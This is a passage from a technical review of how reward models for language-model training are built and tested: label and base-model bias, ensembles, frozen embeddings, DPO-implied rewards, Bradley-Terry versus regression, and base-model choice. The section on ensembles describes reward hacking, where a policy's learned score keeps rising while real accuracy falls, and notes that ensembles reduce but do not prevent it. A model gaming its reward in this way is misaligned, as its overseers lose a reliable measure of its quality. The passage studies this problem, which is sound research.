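| Labels | How often judges favour the trait in equally good responses | New labels for the same pairs, from judges without the bias | More pairs from the same judges |
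| Base model | The probabilities it gives to different answers | Many more pairs that bear on the trait | New pairs that don't bear on the trait |
| Training | Nowhere, or only in a weaker form | New participants or response models, so that the shortcut no longer works | More pairs collected in the same way |

A bias created by training is the hardest to identify because it often begins as a small pattern in the labels. Suppose judges pick the longer of two equally good responses 55 per cent of the time. With ample data and one judgment per pair, a well-fitted reward model should learn a margin of about 0.2 in favour of the longer response. If it learns a margin of 1.1, which corresponds to 75 per cent, the labels explain the direction of the bias but not its size. Researchers can detect that training has enlarged the bias only if they measure both the labels and the trained model on the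 same equally good pairs.

The preference for certain language models in PRISM probably comes from both the labels and the training. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, with a rank correlation above 0.8, so the labels contain a real preference. In training, the reward models learned to use that preference as a shortcut, which failed on pairs where a user chose a less popular model's response.

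Labels can also transfer a base model's values from one reward model to another. ArmoRM, the reward model that supplied most of the labels in Skywork's original dataset, was built on Llama 3 and is among the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. A reward model built on Gemma and trained on those labels may learn some of Llama's values, and a researcher who looked only at its base model would miss their source.

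One experiment could separate the effects of labels and base models on both length bias and value bias. A team would take one set of prompts and responses, collect labels from people and from an AI judge, and train reward models from Llama and Gemma on each set of labels at several sizes. They would measure the base models before training, then test every reward model on the padded mathematics solutions and the one-word questions. If the length results differ mainly between the two sets of labels, and the word rankings differ mainly between Llama and Gemma, the two biases have different origins. To test for shortcuts created by training, the team would also need a second set of pairs from new participants and different language models.

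## Whether claims about training methods recur across datasets

Researchers have published claims about which base model and loss are best for building a reward model, and how many models to train, often based on a single preference dataset. Four of these claims have been tested further, with mixed results.

### Combining several reward models

Over-optimisation means raising the learned score without improving real quality. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of many responses tends to pick ones that the reward model overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, claimed that combining the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) reduces the problem.

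The study used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment because it was not feasible to have people judge millions of responses. It also compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2, 2 and 8, and give another 3.5 each. The first response ranks higher by the mean, 4 to 3.5, but the second ranks higher by the lowest score. The second can also rank higher under the variance method, because only the first response's scores vary.

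Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When the researchers used ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the scores led to it when 25 per cent of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that one network with three scoring layers did about as well under PPO as three separate reward models.

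Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, re-tested both papers' main finding on new responses and labels. They took 40,000 prompts from each half of HH-RLHF, had three language models write ten responses to each prompt, and labelled pairs with gold reward models. They added errors, mostly to close pairs, so that about 5, 30, 40 or 45 per cent of the labels were wrong. To save computing time, they used Gemma 2B to turn every response into a fixed embedding and trained only a small model on top, either a neural network or LightGBM, which builds decision trees. Each ensemble averaged the scores of ten such models. Across two tasks, five amounts of data and five repeats of each setup, they trained 12,000 models.

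The ensembles gave significantly better results, but the gain shrank when fewer than 5 per cent of the labels were wrong. A simple model explains why. Suppose that true quality and each reward model's error are normally distributed with the same spread, and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. If a developer picks the response with the highest average score from k models, the share of its apparent advantage that is real is

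1 / (1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With one model, half of the advantage is real. With ten models, the real share is 91 per cent if their errors are unrelated and 65 per cent if ρ is 0.5, but still half if they all make the same errors, because averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Averaging therefore helps most when the models are erratic, which is likely when many labels are wrong.

The re-test supports the general claim but not the stronger one about cautious rules. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to conservative modelling, but they used the mean, which is the least cautious of the three rules and the one that had failed with noisy labels in the original study. They also used gold reward models both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. This design could not reveal a bias that people or AI judges pass on through their labels, because it treats the gold model's preferences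 as correct.

Shared errors limit how well ensembles work in practice. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles hold up better under optimisation if their members come from separate pretraining runs, but they still don't eliminate reward hacking because all the members share some faults. *UMM-RM* (2025) likewise cites work that stresses the need for diverse reward signals. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different developers while training one of them on school mathematics. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average judgment kept getting more favourable. These judges were not trained reward models, and one of them was the model in training, which may have made the judgment easier to exploit. The claim that ensembles reduce over-optimisation has held so far, but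 developers should not expect ensembles to prevent it.

### Frozen embeddings as a cheap test

The main argument for frozen embeddings is that they require less compute. Sun and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 samples in 28 seconds on a CPU, while adapting Gemma 2B on the same amount of data took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. Training all 12,000 of their models took less than a day. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a much faster GPU just to generate and score their best-of-n responses. Frozen embeddings make it possible to repeat a comparison over many datasets and seeds, which few teams have the compute to do with full training.

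Whether results from small reward models on frozen embeddings carry over to fully trained ones depends on the claim. Sun and colleagues compared the two directly and found that the small models matched or beat the fully trained ones when labels were poor or scarce. On the harmless half of HH-RLHF, the small models did about as well at every level of label quality. On the helpful half, the fully trained Gemma 2B models did better and gained more from extra data and cleaner labels. A test on frozen embeddings could therefore misjudge any method whose advantage depends on good labels or large datasets.

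Freezing the embeddings also limits what the reward model can detect. If Gemma's embedding barely changes when a line of code has a wrong sign, no method trained on top can learn to penalise the error, and two methods may look equal for that reason alone. Tests with frozen embeddings provide little evidence about a method meant to stop a large network from memorising its training pairs, because the small model trained on top of them has fewer than 0.6 million adjustable weights. They can't test DPO at all, since DPO works by changing the language model.

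For ensembles, the experiments with frozen embeddings and those with full training agree on the direction of the effect, which is some evidence in favour of using frozen embeddings. But one agreement is not enough to validate the approach for other claims. A team could compare two methods on a dozen datasets with frozen embeddings, then retrain fully on three of them, including the one with the most surprising result. If the order of the methods matches on all three, the other nine results become more credible. Sun and colleagues concede that full training may become the better choice as computing gets cheaper.

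### Separate reward models against the reward implied by DPO

A language model trained with DPO gives a response y to a prompt x an implied reward of

r(x, y) = β log [π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is the model before DPO and β is a constant. Suppose training raises the log-probability of one response from −120 to −112 and lowers that of another from −100 to −107. With β = 0.03, the implied rewards are 0.24 and −0.21, so the first response wins by a margin of 0.45. The language model would still be more likely to write the second one, because the reward depends only on the change.

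In theory, an explicit reward model, which has its own scoring layer, can learn the same preferences as an implicit one. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether this holds in practice. They trained both kinds separately on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Arena votes, using three base models with three random seeds each. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the explicit model's lead over the implicit one in percentage points, calculated from the average accuracies.

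| Training data | Base model | Lead on its own held-out pairs | Average lead on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 7B | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma 2B | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma 7B | −3.6 | 2.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Arena votes | Gemma 2B | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Arena votes | Gemma 7B | −2.1 | 1.0 |
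| Arena votes | Mistral 7B | −2.3 | 2.0 |

On familiar data, neither the explicit reward model nor the implied reward is consistently more accurate. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model is more accurate in all nine rows. Across all five kinds of shift between training and test data in the study, the implied reward is 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent at worst.

Two of those shifts change only one thing. In one, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same people. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and GPT-4 as the judge but had versions of Llama 3 write new responses. The explicit model did better both times, so the gap can appear without a change of judge.

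The detailed results are less uniform. With Gemma 2B, the implied reward did better in 4 of the 15 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar test set, including training on Arena votes and testing on UltraFeedback or Nectar. On RewardBench, the explicit model scored higher after training on UltraFeedback (69.4 against 63.8) and HH-RLHF (68.5 against 61.6), but lower after training on Arena votes (56.3 against 60.1). Noise may explain some of this. When Gemma 2B is trained on Arena votes, the explicit model's average lead is 3.0 points in the main results but only 0.8 when calculated from the figures for individual test sets, which perhaps come from a single run.

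The evidence is also narrower than nine wins out of nine suggests. There are only three training datasets, and if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on all three a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers tuned both methods on UltraFeedback and used the same settings for the other two datasets. Some of the tests overlap with the training data, since Nectar takes prompts from both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Even so, this is one of the better designs for testing a claim about methods, because it matches the two methods' training data and repeats the comparison on datasets with different judges.

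The later paper *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats the gap as established and looks for its cause in how the two kinds of model compute their scores. One difference is that the implied reward adds up changes in the probability of each successive token, so it depends directly on the exact wording of a response, whereas an explicit model computes its score from a single internal summary of the whole text.

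*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, reports average scores of 55.4 per cent for the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B and 64.7 per cent for an explicit Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The DPO model scores lower in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. But the two models learned from different preference data, so the nine-point difference can't be attributed to the method. Lambert and colleagues' comparison of finished models had the same weakness. The claim that explicit reward models generalise better than DPO models is fairly well supported when both train on the same pairs, and the advantage is probably a few points. The claim doesn't hold for every combination of training and test data.

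### Bradley-Terry against rating regression

Some developers train reward models on ratings instead of preferences. Annotators rate each response separately, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. This method, called regression, is hard to compare with Bradley-Terry training because most datasets contain only ratings or only preferences. If a dataset's builder derives preferences by subtracting one response's rating from another's, both methods use the same information, but the Bradley-Terry model's training data lacks whatever annotators would notice only by comparing responses side by side.

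Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released direct comparisons of the responses that annotators had already rated in HelpSteer2. The ratings and comparisons correlated at 0.90, but annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench.

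| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five rated attributes | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, larger margin required for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| The same multiplied loss, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |

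Wang and colleagues conclude that the best version of each method does about equally well, provided that the loss uses the strength of the preference. How the loss uses strength also seems to matter. Suppose the chosen response is labeled "much better" (strength 3) and the model already scores it 1 point higher than the rejected one. The ordinary loss is 0.31. Multiplying that by the strength gives 0.94. Requiring a margin of 3 points instead gives 2.13, so the model receives a large correction even though it already prefers the right response.

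This is a careful comparison, but the differences are too small to rank the methods. For each method, the researchers tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench and reported the best score. They also chose the weights for the five attributes by their RewardBench results. An accuracy of 93 per cent on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, so a gap of 0.3 points would mean little even without this selection. The training data isn't perfectly matched either, because the Bradley-Terry models were trained on 6,766 pairs for one pass and the regression models on the larger rated dataset for two.

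A second test on the same data gave a very different result. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, once by regression on HelpSteer2's five attributes and once with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on HelpSteer2-Preference. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. The corresponding gap in Wang and colleagues' table is 0.9 points.

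Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap closes as base models get stronger, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their own figures don't support this well. The gap is 15.8 points for Gemma 2 9B, their strongest regression model, and only 2.8 for the original Gemma 2B. They also report that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting. Many Bradley-Terry models scored below 60 per cent on a test where guessing gets 50, so failed training runs may explain much of the difference. The near-tie has not recurred on smaller models, and it is still unclear whether model size or training difficulties explain this.

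Neither study tests the claim on a second dataset. Such a test would require ratings and preferences for the same responses, as well as the strength of each preference. UltraFeedback and PRISM don't qualify, because their preferences come from their ratings. HelpSteer2's annotators always rated the two responses before comparing them, so their comparisons may partly repeat their ratings. In a new dataset, half of the annotators should compare the responses before rating them. The cheapest option may be to collect ratings for MultiPref, which already records the strength of each preference.

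### Choosing a base model

Ahrabian and colleagues mainly asked which base model makes the best reward model. About half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a version of Llama 3. The researchers found that replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size improved scores by 3 to 14 per cent.

Their two rounds of training show how much a model's RewardBench rank, out of 40, depends on the training method and labels.

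| Base model | Regression score | Rank | Bradley-Terry score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 1 | 72.3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 2 | 76.1 | 1 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 3 | 57.7 | 33 (tied) |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.3 | 4 | 60.9 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 7 | 68.7 | 6 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 30 | 74.1 | 2 |

The full ranking did not hold. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.3, and four base models are in the top ten of both. Falcon3 10B did well with regression but was one of the worst models with Bradley-Terry training. It got 53.1 per cent of the easy chat questions right with Bradley-Terry, against 95.5 with regression, which again looks like a training failure. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show how much of the difference between the rankings is noise.

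Some narrower findings held under both methods. In each of the three size classes, the best Qwen2.5 model beat the Llama model that served as the standard choice. So did the best Gemma 2 model in the two classes that include one. The version of Tulu 3 8B trained only on example answers made a better reward model than either of the later versions, one of which had also gone through DPO and the other through DPO and reinforcement learning.

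HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference are not independent datasets, because they have the same prompts, responses and annotators. The label format also changed together with the loss, so the experiment can't show which of these changes altered the ranking. It also can't show whether Qwen2.5 would keep its lead on PRISM or HH-RLHF. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets might reveal different behaviour.

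### New tests are commoner than new training data

In these cases, later researchers more often changed something other than the preference data. *RMGAP* evaluated finished models on a new test, and Ahrabian and colleagues changed the base models but kept the dataset and benchmark that Wang and colleagues had used. Sun and colleagues retrained on new responses and labels, but only with frozen embeddings. Lin and colleagues came closest to a full replication because they retrained both kinds of reward model on three datasets, but within a single study.

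A new test set is a poor substitute for new training data because it can favour one model's training labels. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Wang and colleagues' best model scored 85.7 and a Skywork model built on Gemma 2 scored 91.4. The two were within about two points of each other on the subsets that people had labelled, but Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 had labelled. Its training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged. Comparing the two training methods by these scores would therefore mostly measure how closely each model's training labels resembled GPT-4's.

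Retraining takes more compute than running a benchmark, but it is feasible at small scale. Lin and colleagues report that training a 2-billion-parameter reward model on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, and that DPO took about twice as long. Repeating their comparison with three seeds on another dataset of that size would take about 108 hours, less than a sixth of the time Coste and colleagues used for their best-of-n responses. PRISM would be a good dataset to start with because it is smaller and fairly independent of UltraFeedback.
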